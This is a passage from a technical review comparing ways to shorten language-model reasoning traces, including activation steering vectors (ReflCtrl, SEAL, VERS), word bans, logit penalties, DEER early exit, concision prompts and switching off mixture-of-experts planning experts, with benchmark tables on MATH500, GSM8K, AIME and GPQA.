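Using the judge's better labels instead of keywords did not improve the vector. With the judge-label vector at α = −0.48, the Llama model scored 82.9% on MATH500 using 2,765 tokens, about the same as with the keyword vector at twice the strength. On GSM8K, the model was 0.8 points less accurate than with the keyword vector, and its responses were nearly the same length.

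Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) later re-ran ReflCtrl in *Reflection Steering*, with α = −0.48 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH500, it shortened traces by 18.6% on QwQ-32B, slightly more than in the original experiment, and by 13.9% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, while accuracy fell by 1.4 and 1.0 points respectively. On Qwen3-8B it made traces 2.4% longer, so a default setting evidently does not carry over to every model.

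Their own method edits every token but makes the size of the edit depend on the hidden state:

h ← h − c (d · h) d

where d has unit length and c is 0.3 in the main experiments. This removes 30% of whatever the state already contains along the reflection direction, so a state with almost no such component barely changes. They applied it only in layers where trial edits had reliably reduced reflection words. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut MATH500 tokens by 21.8% and accuracy by 0.1 points. In a further test on 500 new problems, with the protocol fixed in advance, the figures were 21.0% and 0.6 points. When Hu and colleagues added a fixed vector in the same layers instead, traces on GPQA Diamond grew by 28%. Restricting the edit to step starts is therefore only one way to avoid the damage from steering at every token.

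### A dial against a ban

Yan and colleagues compared ReflCtrl with NoWait, a word ban by Wang and colleagues that blocks 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "now". They plotted accuracy against trace length on GSM8K and MATH500. Steering produces a curve as α changes, while the ban gives a single point. At similar lengths, steering lost less accuracy than the ban.

The choice of models favored steering. The comparison used two distilled models, Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, and Wang and colleagues had already found that their ban hurt distilled models more as questions got harder. The ban had worked well on QwQ-32B, which appears in the other ReflCtrl experiments but not in this comparison. The result shows that steering is gentler on distilled models, but it doesn't show which method is better for models trained directly by reinforcement learning.

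A steering vector's adjustable strength is an advantage over a ban, but a logit penalty is adjustable too. A penalty on a shorter list of words would also leave words like "but" and "now" available for ordinary derivations. Such a penalty is a stronger baseline than a ban for judging a steering vector, and a slightly earlier paper had tested it.

### SEAL against a tuned logit penalty

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, sort steps into execution (working through the problem), reflection (checking) and transition (switching to another approach). They, too, split traces at blank lines and label steps by keywords. A step that begins with "Alternatively" or mentions "another approach" is a transition, for instance. From traces on 1,000 MATH training problems, they averaged the hidden states at the blank lines and computed

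S = mean over execution steps − mean over reflection and transition steps

This vector points towards execution, so a positive strength reduces checking and switching. The program adds it at the end of each step in one layer (layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models), with α = 1.

The logit penalty made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely. Chen and colleagues tried penalties of 1, 3, 10 and 20 and found that 3 usually worked best, so they did some tuning of this method too. The table shows MATH500 results with greedy decoding, as in the paper's main experiments, and with random sampling, averaged over three runs. In the table, the penalty applies to both reflection and transition words.

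| Model | Decoding | No intervention | Logit penalty | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Greedy | 67.0% (4,526) | 76.6% (3,340) | 78.0% (3,154) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Sampled | 79.9% (4,021) | 80.3% (3,218) | 81.6% (2,976) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Greedy | 85.8% (3,389) | 87.4% (2,807) | 89.4% (2,661) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Sampled | 89.7% (3,334) | 90.3% (2,831) | 91.3% (2,695) |
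| QwQ-32B-Preview | Greedy | 90.4% (2,113) | 89.4% (1,966) | 91.0% (1,716) |
| QwQ-32B | Sampled | 91.1% (3,650) | 92.1% (3,150) | 92.5% (3,160) |

The paper's headline gain of 11 points, in the first row, was measured with greedy decoding. Switching the unmodified 1.5B model to sampling raised its score by 12.9 points, and adding the vector under sampling raised it by only 1.7 more. Under greedy decoding, small reasoning models easily fall into loops, endlessly rechecking their work and switching approaches. The vector and the penalty each break some of those loops, but sampling avoids many of them.

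With sampling, SEAL scored 1.3, 1.0 and 0.4 points higher than the penalty on MATH500, and 4.0, 2.5 and 1.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench. Any one of these gaps could be chance, since a point on MATH500 is five questions, but SEAL was ahead in all six comparisons. The penalty saved between about two thirds and all of the tokens that SEAL saved, so penalizing a list of words gave most of the benefit for someone who mainly wants shorter traces.

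Rewording probably explains part of the remaining difference. Chen and colleagues counted more reflection and transition steps phrased in other ways, such as "let me double-check", when they applied the penalty, and fewer when they used steering. The penalty blocks particular openings without changing the model's tendency to check, which the vector seems to reduce.

Timing could explain another part of the vector's lead. SEAL and ReflCtrl both act only at the boundaries between steps, whereas a standard penalty applies at every token, including places where "wait" or "check" belongs in the sentence. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, a penalty that changed as the trace progressed did far better than a constant one. Testing a penalty applied only at the start of each step would show how much of the lead comes from editing hidden states and how much from timing.

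### A prompt test under a tight token limit

Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compare reflection vectors with a prompt. They doubted the keyword labels, so they took 541 places where keywords had marked a reflection or transition in traces from the distilled 1.5B model, and had the model continue ten times from the text just before each one. The behaviour did not recur in any of the ten continuations at 54% of the places. It recurred in at least eight of the ten at only 36 places (6.7%).

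They rebuilt the SEAL vector from those 36 places and also removed four directions that mostly reflected the content of the questions. The results on MATH500 were:

| Method | Accuracy | Words per response | Reflection keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8% | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| "Use less reflection" in the prompt | 67.2% | 1,116 | 24.3 |
| Vector built from that prompt | 61.0% | 1,604 | 39.4 |
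| SEAL | 73.4% | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| Filtered vector | 78.4% | 1,008 | 10.7 |

One short instruction cut response length by 28% and reflection keywords by 38%, even though the model follows instructions poorly. These reductions weaken Zhuang and colleagues' interpretation that reflection resists control by prompts. SEAL's responses were about the same length as the prompted ones, but SEAL scored 6.2 points higher, which is the best evidence in the table for steering over prompting.

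However, the tuning was uneven. The experimenters chose the steering strength on held-out questions and the eight-out-of-ten threshold by its accuracy on MATH500 itself, under a shorter token limit. They tested only a few prompt wordings.

Filtering improved the vector, raising SEAL's accuracy in the shorter runs from 42.6% to 49.6%, while vectors built from equally many randomly chosen places averaged 42.5%. In ReflCtrl, by contrast, cleaner labels made little difference. But the two checks differ, since a judge decides whether the text is a reflection, while the repeated continuations show whether the model was strongly disposed to reflect at that point.

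The larger problem is the limit of 4,096 tokens per response, combined with greedy decoding. Such a limit favors whichever method finishes more of its responses. In an example from *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model limited to 512 tokens on GSM8K got 99.0% of its finished responses right and 31.8% of those cut off. At those rates, lowering the share of cut-off responses from 40% to 20% would add 13 points without any improvement in the reasoning. This is an upper estimate, since questions with cut-off responses are usually harder. Still, limits can change scores more than most interventions do. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that lowering the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 reduced a 4B Qwen model's score from 62.4% to 31.9%, with over 90% of responses cut off.

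Zhuang and colleagues do not report how many responses hit the limit, but for the unmodified model the share must have been substantial. With the same model, questions and greedy decoding, Chen and colleagues measured an average of 4,526 tokens, which is already more than the limit. The runs at 1,024 tokens point the same way:

| Token limit | No intervention | SEAL | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
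| 1,024 | 18.2% | 42.6% | 50.4% |
| 4,096 | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

The filtered vector's lead over the unmodified model shrinks from 32.2 points to 17.6 as the token limit rises, which is what one would expect if steering helps largely by letting the model finish in time. The same vector also helped two other 1.5B models under the 4,096-token limit. The gain was smallest (8.6 points) in DeepScaleR, whose unmodified responses were the shortest.

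Extending the limit alone would probably not show whether the vector improves the model's mathematics, because a looping trace runs into any limit. SEAL's gain on the 1.5B model was 12.6 points here and 11.0 in its original greedy test, which allowed longer responses. The gain fell to 1.7 points only with sampling. With enough tokens and ordinary sampling, the unmodified model scored 79.9% in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and 80.6% in those by Zhang and colleagues, both slightly above the 78.4% that the best vector reached under the limit. Differences in scoring may account for a point or two, but there is little sign that the vector makes the model better at mathematics.

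The gain is real for a user limited to 4,096 tokens. But budget forcing could also recover some of the lost questions without a vector, so it should be included in the comparison.

The capped results do support a narrower claim, that these vectors shorten traces without badly damaging the reasoning, but this is not true of every vector. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) describes one that pushes the model towards stopping. On 64 problems, the unmodified distilled 7B model finished 80% of its traces and reached 72% accuracy. With the vector, traces were 31% shorter and more of them finished, but accuracy fell to about 56%.

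## Steering, word bans, early exit and a prompt on the same mathematics questions

SEAL could have outperformed a logit penalty because its vector acted only between steps, while the penalty acted on every token. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested a word ban that applies only at the paragraph breaks where a steering vector acts. It also covers SEAL, confidence-based early exit and a concision prompt. Most of the comparisons use the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B.

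### A vector made from edited descriptions

VERS relies on a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models. The verbalizer writes a description of a hidden state, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Training pushes the rebuilt state towards the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a pair to steer Claude Opus 4.6 when it was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They changed references to rabbits in the description to references to mice, rebuilt hidden states from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own state. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time.

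Vitenko did the same with reflection. The material was one correct solution to an AIME 2025 problem, with 35 paragraph breaks after which the model began a new paragraph with a doubt marker such as "Wait" or "But". The verbalizer's description of each break ends with a prediction of the text to come. Vitenko replaced that prediction with a fixed one in which the derivation simply continues. If e is the original description, e′ the edited one and R the reconstructor, each break gives a difference

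δ = R(e′) − R(e)

The steering vector v is the average of the 35 differences, each scaled to unit length, and the average is then scaled to unit length too. During generation, the program adds v at layer 20 of 28, at every paragraph break in the thinking block after the first 256 tokens:

h ← h + α‖h‖v

At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the hidden state itself. Because this edit is so large, a random-vector control is needed to check whether its size alone shortens the output. On reliably solved GSM8K questions, three random vectors of the same length left the output unchanged or made it up to 19% longer, while VERS shortened it by 43%.

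The autoencoder's own contribution is less clear. It captures 63% of the variation in hidden states from web and chat text but only 30% from reasoning traces, and its descriptions contain invented details. Vitenko did not check whether passing hand-written texts through the reconstructor alone would give an equally good vector. For comparison, Vitenko built a standard mean-difference vector from 297 traces, contrasting hidden states before "Wait" paragraphs with those before ordinary paragraphs.

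### Stopping when a trial answer looks certain

The early-exit method in the comparison is DEER, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. It treats each "Wait" as a possible place to stop. When the model writes the word, the program replaces it with a phrase that asks for the final answer, and the model writes a short trial answer. The program then averages the probability of the likeliest token at each position of that answer:

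C = (1/n) Σ max p(aₜ)

If C exceeds a threshold, usually 0.95, the program writes the end-of-thinking token and the model presents its solution. Otherwise the program discards the trial answer and the model continues from where it was.

Qwen3 models tend to give high probabilities even to wrong trial answers. For these models, the method's code page, *DEER* (2025), specifies a geometric mean of the token probabilities, which a single low-probability token lowers more than it would an arithmetic mean. It also requires the model itself to write the end-of-thinking token after the trial answer. Vitenko used the official Qwen3 settings, with at most ten trial answers per response, and included the discarded trial tokens in the token count.

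### The 400-question comparison

The questions come from the part of the MATH test set outside MATH500, with the same mix of difficulty levels as MATH500. Each method produced four responses per question. The limit of 32,768 tokens was about six times the length of the average unmodified response, so cut-off responses should distort the results much less than in the reflection-vector tests with tight limits. Both word bans block eight words, including "Wait", "But" and "However". One ban applies everywhere, and the other applies only to the first token of a paragraph, from token 256 on, which matches the vector's schedule.

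| Method | Mean tokens | Token saving | Change in accuracy, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention (91.4% correct) | 5,520 | | |
| VERS, α = 1 | 3,744 | 32.2% | −3.12 (−4.62 to −1.69) |
| VERS, α = 0.5 | 3,877 | 29.8% | −1.62 (−3.00 to −0.31) |
| Ban at paragraph starts | 4,151 | 24.8% | −2.62 (−4.00 to −1.31) |
| Global ban | 3,836 | 30.5% | −5.06 (−7.00 to −3.25) |
| SEAL, default | 4,617 | 16.4% | −1.06 (−2.38 to +0.25) |
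| SEAL, tuned strength | 4,491 | 18.6% | −1.75 (−3.38 to −0.25) |
| SEAL's vector on the VERS schedule, α = 0.5 | 4,445 | 19.5% | −2.25 (−3.69 to −0.94) |
| DEER | 3,444 | 37.6% | −2.94 (−4.75 to −1.31) |

The ban at paragraph starts kept about four fifths of the global ban's saving with about half the accuracy loss, probably because it still allows "but" and "however" in the middle of a derivation. Much of the damage in earlier tests of word bans may therefore have come from applying them everywhere.

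Steering still leads when the timing is equal, but by less. The next table shows the result for half-strength VERS minus each other method's result, so positive numbers favor VERS.

| Rival | Difference in token saving, points | Difference in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at paragraph starts | +5.0 (+1.7 to +8.4) | +1.00 (−0.38 to +2.38) |
| SEAL, default | +13.4 (+10.4 to +16.4) | −0.56 (−2.06 to +0.88) |
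| SEAL, tuned strength | +11.1 (+7.4 to +14.9) | +0.12 (−1.31 to +1.62) |
| SEAL's vector on the VERS schedule | +10.3 (+7.0 to +13.9) | +0.62 (−0.81 to +2.06) |
| DEER | −7.9 (−12.5 to −3.2) | +1.31 (−0.31 to +2.94) |

The differences in token saving are all statistically reliable, but none of the differences in accuracy are. Before the runs, Vitenko set a rule that the winner of a comparison must save more tokens and that the interval for its accuracy difference must stay above −2 points. By this rule, half-strength VERS beats the ban at paragraph starts, tuned SEAL, and SEAL's vector on the same schedule. DEER beats full-strength VERS, which saved 5.4 points less with almost the same accuracy. Half-strength VERS and DEER tie, since one saves more tokens and the other may lose less accuracy. The intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, which matters most for half-strength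 VERS's narrow win over the ban.

Vitenko doesn't report a direct comparison between VERS and the global ban. But half-strength VERS saved nearly as many tokens as the ban, and their accuracy intervals in the first table don't overlap, so VERS's accuracy advantage there is probably real.

The comparison slightly disadvantaged the bans because they had no adjustable strength, whereas Vitenko tried 16 combinations of strength and starting point for VERS on development questions. Chen and colleagues had found that a mild penalty usually worked better than a severe one. The comparison did not include a mild penalty at paragraph starts, which could plausibly close a five-point gap in tokens or recover some of the lost accuracy.

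### Whether early exit costs accuracy

DEER's loss of almost three points conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues, who invented it. In the first version of their paper, the distilled 7B model's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.9% to 57.6%, with 30% fewer tokens. In the version published in 2026, they report average gains of 0.3 to 5.0 points across 11 models.

A low token limit may explain part of the early gains. In the first version, the unmodified 7B model averaged 3,787 tokens on AIME 2024 and solved 26.7% of the problems. Zhang and colleagues found that the same model averaged 10,306 tokens and solved 53.5%, so the limit probably cut off many of the unmodified model's traces.

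Other groups have found losses like Vitenko's. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, ran DEER and NoWait, the 17-word ban that Yan and colleagues had compared with ReflCtrl, on three larger Qwen3 models. Each entry is an average over five benchmarks and shows the change in accuracy in points, with the token saving in brackets.

| Model | Word ban | DEER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.8 (26%) | −2.6 (30%) |
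| Qwen3-14B | −1.2 (20%) | −1.4 (24%) |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.4 (24%) | −1.6 (23%) |

DEER's advantage over a global ban is much smaller here than on the 1.7B model, and it disappears at 32B. The global ban's poor result in Vitenko's experiment may be due more to the model's very small size than to a general weakness of bans.

Xiang and colleagues found that DEER also took longer per MATH500 question, 4.2 seconds compared with 3.1 without it, even though it cut the tokens by 42%. They partly blame the implementation, which makes all questions wait for each other before it evaluates the trial answers. A steering vector or a ban needs no trial answers, so it avoids this delay.

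### A one-line prompt on grade-school problems

Vitenko tested the concision prompt in a separate comparison on the full GSM8K test, not on the 400 questions. The concision prompt added these lines to the system prompt: "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." VERS ran at full strength.

| Questions | Accuracy without intervention | VERS: saving and change in accuracy | Prompt: saving and change in accuracy |
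|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,319 | 90.3% | 45.8%, −0.82 (−1.42 to −0.21) | 34.9%, −0.09 (−0.83 to +0.63) |
| 997 easy ones | 99.1% | 42.6%, −1.03 (−1.50 to −0.58) | 36.6%, −0.98 (−1.55 to −0.45) |
| 322 others | 63.3% | 51.0%, −0.16 (−2.25 to +1.86) | 32.1%, +2.64 (+0.08 to +5.36) |

On the easy questions, meaning those the model had solved in all four earlier attempts, VERS saved six points more than the prompt, and the two reduced accuracy equally. That is a small gain for the work of training an autoencoder and modifying the software that runs the model.

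On the other 322, the prompt was 2.80 points more accurate than VERS (0.16 to 5.43). Its gain over the unmodified model is harder to explain. Cut-off responses are an unlikely cause, because fewer than 1% of the unmodified model's responses were cut off on an even harder set with the same token limit. The interval barely excludes zero, so I would not rely much on the gain. It is safer to conclude that the prompt shortened these traces by a third without hurting accuracy.

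Saving a third is a lot for a kind of model that often ignores requests to be concise, but the wording mattered. On the 400 development questions, this prompt saved 30.3% and a second concision prompt only 5.9%. Xiang and colleagues likewise found that a prompt with an estimated token budget hardly shortened Qwen3's output. Somebody who tried only one ineffective wording would conclude that prompting doesn't work. Only two wordings were tested, so a better one may well exist.

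Prompting did less well on MATH500. It saved 23.9% of tokens and lost 1.75 points of accuracy, while full-strength VERS saved 31.3% and lost 3.05 points. Half-strength VERS would have been a better comparison. On the 400 similar questions, it saved 29.8% and lost 1.62 points, which suggests that it saves about six percentage points more tokens than prompting for a similar loss of accuracy. That estimate compares results on different questions, and there is no direct test on the same ones.

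### What changes besides the doubt markers

Vitenko counts a paragraph as a reflection step if its first sentence contains one of 13 English doubt markers, such as "Wait". An earlier test applied VERS and the mean-difference vector separately at every paragraph break, with α = 1, on 150 questions, almost all from GSM8K. They removed 90% and 91% of these steps, respectively, but VERS shortened the median thinking by 55% and the mean-difference vector by only 27%. Removing reflection steps evidently accounts for only part of a vector's effect on length.

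We can't tell whether the rest of the shortening did any harm. VERS lost 4.7 points in this test and the mean-difference vector lost 2.7, but both intervals are at least about 15 points wide.

Counting markers can also mislead. On one problem about the area of an ellipse, every method reached the correct answer, 15π. The unmodified model used 3,682 tokens and 13 marked reflection steps. The ban at paragraph starts eliminated the marked steps, but the response still took 3,147 tokens because the model kept checking in Chinese. It wrote "Let me check carefully once more" (translated). Half-strength VERS used 2,603 tokens and kept one geometric check that no marker introduced.

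This is a single example, and steering has the same weakness. On competition problems, full-strength VERS made the 1.7B model switch into Chinese in 37% of its responses, so the English count would overstate the drop in checking there too.

Vitenko also measured how much steering affects later tokens through the attention cache. For 789 steered responses, Vitenko computed the probability of each token with and without steering, keeping the text the same. The probability of the token right after a steered break typically changed by a factor of several hundred. Of the other 1.9 million tokens, 99.1% changed in probability by less than 20%.

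VERS acts almost entirely on how each new paragraph begins, and that beginning then influences the text that follows. Small changes could still add up over thousands of tokens, but the effect is close to that of a context-dependent logit bias at paragraph starts. Unlike the ban, the vector can also favor particular continuations, which would explain why it saves more at the same positions.

### Stopping at a settled answer or steering the rest

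Early exit is based on the assumption that further thinking adds little once the answer has settled. To test this, Vitenko had the 1.7B model think about 387 development questions and asked for its current answer at each paragraph break. Once four answers in a row agreed, typically after about 540 thinking tokens, Vitenko continued the same text in five ways.

| After the answer settles | Further thinking tokens | Accuracy | Change, points (95% interval) |
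|---|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 0 | 39.5% | −13.7 (−17.8 to −9.6) |
| End the thinking and write an answer | 0 | 49.4% | −3.9 (−7.3 to −0.5) |
| Keep thinking normally | 2,388 | 53.2% | |
| Keep thinking with VERS | 588 | 53.0% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.7) |
| Keep thinking with the mean-difference vector | 1,468 | 54.5% | +1.3 (−1.3 to +3.8) |

The ten-point gap between the first two rows comes from letting the model write out a solution after the thinking ends. Lin and colleagues' early cut-off baseline did not allow this.

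VERS removed three quarters of the remaining thinking with no measurable loss. This is the best evidence in the study that shortening the later reasoning can be better than cutting it off, but it is not conclusive. The interval includes a loss of three points, Vitenko doesn't directly compare steering with ending the thinking, and these questions were among those used to choose the strength of VERS.

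Repeated agreement is a poor stopping rule, too. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, replayed 3,520 such rules on saved traces and found none that met their targets for both accuracy and token saving. The agreeing answers are often guesses that the model makes because it is asked for an answer. In the first tenth of a trace, two wordings of that request got different answers 54% of the time. Under a rule that required 12 agreeing answers, 216 stops fixed an answer that the model later changed in the full trace. In 155 of those cases the model would have corrected a mistake, and in 16 it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

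Mo and colleagues tested DEER with the same procedure. At a saving of 28%, it lost 0.5 points, compared with 6.0 for the best agreement rule. Vitenko's settled-answer test therefore shows that a simple stopping rule reduces accuracy, but it isn't evidence against early exit based on confidence.

According to *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), a 1.5B model that keeps reasoning after reaching a correct answer loses that answer in only 1–4% of continuations. The reason to stop early is then mostly to save computation, and steering can do this while leaving the model some room to correct itself.

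### Competition problems

The model has less room to correct itself where it most needs to. Vitenko tested 128 problems from the AIME, AMC and HMMT mathematics competitions, with eight responses to each. Each entry gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the token saving in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERS, main strength | −7.0 (14.1%) | −3.2 (11.1%) |
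| VERS, α = 0.5 | −5.6 (11.7%) | not run |
| Mean-difference vector from the same model | −5.7 (9.3%) | −2.4 (8.8%) |
| SEAL, default | −4.3 (3.7%) | −2.1 (6.3%) |
| Ban at paragraph starts | −6.5 (12.6%) | −2.6 (13.1%) |
| DEER | −2.2 (7.6%) | −2.7 (8.5%) |

Every method's estimated accuracy fell. The interval includes zero only for DEER on the smaller model and for SEAL and the mean-difference vector on the larger one. Steering has no visible advantage over the ban here. On the 8B model, the ban saved slightly more tokens and lost slightly less accuracy, but these differences are too small to mean much. The concision prompt, which did well on the harder GSM8K questions, is again missing from the comparison.

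The same pattern appears within MATH500. Full-strength VERS did not lower accuracy on the easiest of the five levels, but lowered it by 2.0 points on the fourth and 8.2 on the fifth. The reduction in tokens was also smallest on the fifth. The obvious explanation is that more of the model's checks are necessary on hard problems, but steering strongly at every paragraph break could also damage long derivations in other ways. Vitenko's tests don't show how much each contributes.

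### An attempt to spare the useful checks

A vector that removed only unnecessary checks would have an advantage over a ban. To look for one, Vitenko took 43,539 reflection steps from the 1.7B model's traces, each with up to three of the paragraphs that followed, and labeled them by forcing an answer before and after. Only 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one. The answer was right both times in 41.4% and wrong both times in 55.6%. These labels are rough because a check that leaves the answer unchanged may still have ruled out an error.

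Vitenko first built the vector only from checks that had left a right answer unchanged. It pointed in almost the same direction as a vector built from useful checks (cosine similarity 0.98–0.99). On 400 hard MATH questions, steering with it lost 3.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the ordinary VERS vector. A fixed direction does not seem to separate useful checks from those that leave a right answer unchanged.

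The hidden states contain some information about which checks will help. A probe, or simple classifier, read the hidden state at each paragraph break to predict whether a useful check came next. Given one break before a useful check and one other break, it scored the first higher 84% of the time. Vitenko used the probe as a gate, so that when its score was high, the program did not steer at that break or the next three. A control version skipped about the same share of breaks at random.

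The gate scored 86.75% and random skipping 87.75%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the gate saved only 20.1% of the tokens, compared with 29.5% for random skipping. Useful checks are too rare for the gate to target well. They follow about one break in 200, and the gate, set to fire at one break in ten, catches 37% of them on unsteered traces, so by my calculation fewer than 2% of its firings come right before a useful check. The gate preserved twice as many useful checks per response as random skipping (0.48 versus 0.24), but also more redundant ones (7.6 versus 2.9).

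These are two attempts on one small model, and better labels might change the outcome. Hu and colleagues tried to make the direction more selective by removing the component it shares with reasoning in general. On 350 MATH500 questions they hadn't used to build their vector, Qwen3-30B-A3B used 23.4% fewer tokens and scored 0.1 points higher. They didn't test competition problems or check whether the model still made useful corrections, so their result doesn't settle whether selective steering is possible.

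Vitenko also reversed the vector to make the model doubt more. At a strength of 0.25, marked reflection steps rose from 28.7 to 53.2 per response and the output grew by 35%. Accuracy changed by −0.62 points (−3.50 to +2.25). At full strength, 55% of responses reached the token limit and accuracy fell by five points. Lin and colleagues had gained about a point by slowing their models down, but Vitenko found no gain from the additional doubt.

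### How far the results extend

Vitenko alone trained the autoencoder, built the vectors, set up the rival methods and ran all the tests, and had an incentive to tune VERS more carefully than its rivals. But Vitenko also fixed the main decision rules before the runs, kept the 400 comparison questions separate from the development questions, and published the code along with many results that count against VERS. I would trust the broad ranking of the methods on the 1.7B model, but not a difference of a point or two until another group repeats it.

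The vector carried over to larger Qwen3 models. Vitenko fitted a linear map from the hidden states of the 1.7B model to those of each larger one, applied it to the vector, and tuned the strength again. On the 400 questions, the saving was 31.9% for the 8B model, 30.2% for the 30B and 35.1% for the 235B, with accuracy losses of 0.1 to 0.8 points. The unmodified models already solved 98–99% of these questions, so many of their checks were unnecessary. But the 235B model lost 5.6 points on the competition problems.

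The models share a tokenizer and similar training, so these results don't show that the vector would work in another model family. All the questions are mathematical, with short answers that a program can grade. This helps DEER, because its trial answers take little compute to generate and are easy to score. A vector or a ban needs no trial answers, so either might perform better relative to DEER on programming or open-ended writing.

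Steering can also produce training data. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own shortest correct steered traces. On 1,000 new MATH questions, the fine-tuned model used 33.2% fewer tokens without steering and scored 0.85 points lower. Training on its shortest correct ordinary traces reduced token use by only 0.2%. Fine-tuning on steered traces would remove the need to modify the software that serves the model. A concision prompt or a word ban at paragraph starts could also produce short traces, but Vitenko didn't train on those.

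## Suppressing planning experts against a brevity prompt

Vitenko's test on competition problems did not include a concision prompt. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues tested such a prompt on AIME 2026 and three other benchmarks. They compared it with switching off the parts of the network that are unusually active when the model plans its next step, which is a different internal edit from adding a vector to the hidden state.

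### How to switch an expert off

The edit works only in mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, report that all ten of the highest-ranked models with published architectures use this design. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token, so only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active for each token.

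A small component called the router picks the experts. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix R, which gives each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. The layer runs the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, giving expert e the weight

g(e) = p(e) / Σ p(j), summed over the selected experts

To switch an expert off, the program sets its score below the lowest score in the layer, so the highest-scoring unused expert runs instead. Suppose a layer runs two of its four experts, which have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Normally the first two run, with weights of 0.63 and 0.38. With the first switched off, the second and third run, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) introduced the technique in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* and used it to control behaviours such as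 faithfulness.

Activation steering adds the same vector to the hidden state at every steered token. Switching off an expert changes nothing in a layer where the router would not have selected it, so the size of the edit depends on the context. Adding a steering vector αv also shifts the router's scores by αRv (leaving normalisation aside), so it changes both which experts run and their input. Editing only the scores leaves each expert's input in that layer unchanged. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, use this property to attribute changes in the output to the choice of experts.

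Promoting or suppressing experts may not change what a model writes. When Athmaram and colleagues promoted experts associated with money in Qwen3-30B-A3B, words about money became 3.6 times as likely as when they promoted random experts, but the model didn't write those words more often.

### Finding the planning experts

Wang and colleagues split 330 mathematics traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B into 78,955 sentences and clauses. GPT-5.5 read each one in the context of the full trace and gave it one of six labels:

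| Label | Role in the trace |
|---|---|
| Planning | Sets out what to try next |
| Execution | Works out something new |
| Restatement | Goes over the problem or an earlier result again |
| Fact | Brings in a known theorem, formula or definition |
| Reflection | Doubts, tests or corrects earlier steps |
| Conclusion | Gives a result or marks part of the problem as finished |

These labels show that a word ban leaves many checks alone and interferes with steps that the solution needs. Doubt markers were missing from 29% of the reflection segments. "This seems off", for instance, questions the work without using any of the usual banned words. Markers also appeared in 13% of the execution segments. If a trace had two execution segments for every reflection segment, more than a quarter of the marked segments of these two types would be execution segments. The ReflCtrl keywords had similar problems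 when Yan and colleagues tested them against a judge.

A linear classifier predicted a token's label about as well from the router's scores in nine layers as from the hidden state. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts all six labels equally and has a maximum of 1, was 0.659 with the router's scores and 0.658 with the hidden state. Always guessing the most common label gave 0.096. When the experimenters classified whole segments instead, ignoring the first five tokens of each lowered the macro-F1 only from 0.693 to 0.677, so the router's scores reflect more than opening words like "Wait".

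To find the experts associated with a label b, they computed how much more often the router selects each expert under that label than in general:

a(e) = P(e selected | b) − P(e selected)

They repeated this on traces about code, science, general knowledge and common sense. In layer 12, six of the top ten planning experts were the same in all six datasets.

A "planning expert" is only an expert whose use correlates with planning. Ye and colleagues found that single experts respond to unrelated concepts and that only the sequence of experts across many layers has a clear meaning. Switching one off will probably disturb other kinds of processing too, so the edit has to be judged by its results.

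### The edit and the prompt on four models

The test used four open models and four benchmarks, including AICrypto, a set of multiple-choice questions on cryptography. Results are averages over eight runs on AIME 2026 and three on each of the others. Each entry below gives the change in accuracy in points, with the change in tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | Method | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
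|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Prompt | −0.6 (−27.3%) | −0.6 (−17.4%) | +0.3 (−29.3%) | −0.3 (−30.3%) |
| MATH500 | Experts off | 0.0 (−32.2%) | +0.6 (−23.1%) | +0.4 (−62.4%) | +1.1 (−33.3%) |
| AIME 2026 | Prompt | −7.3 (+0.6%) | −1.7 (−5.7%) | −1.7 (−12.0%) | −5.4 (−10.0%) |
| AIME 2026 | Experts off | +2.2 (−24.9%) | +2.1 (−22.0%) | 0.0 (−18.6%) | +3.3 (−30.9%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Prompt | +0.3 (−9.1%) | −2.5 (−14.0%) | −1.6 (−16.7%) | +0.5 (−13.2%) |
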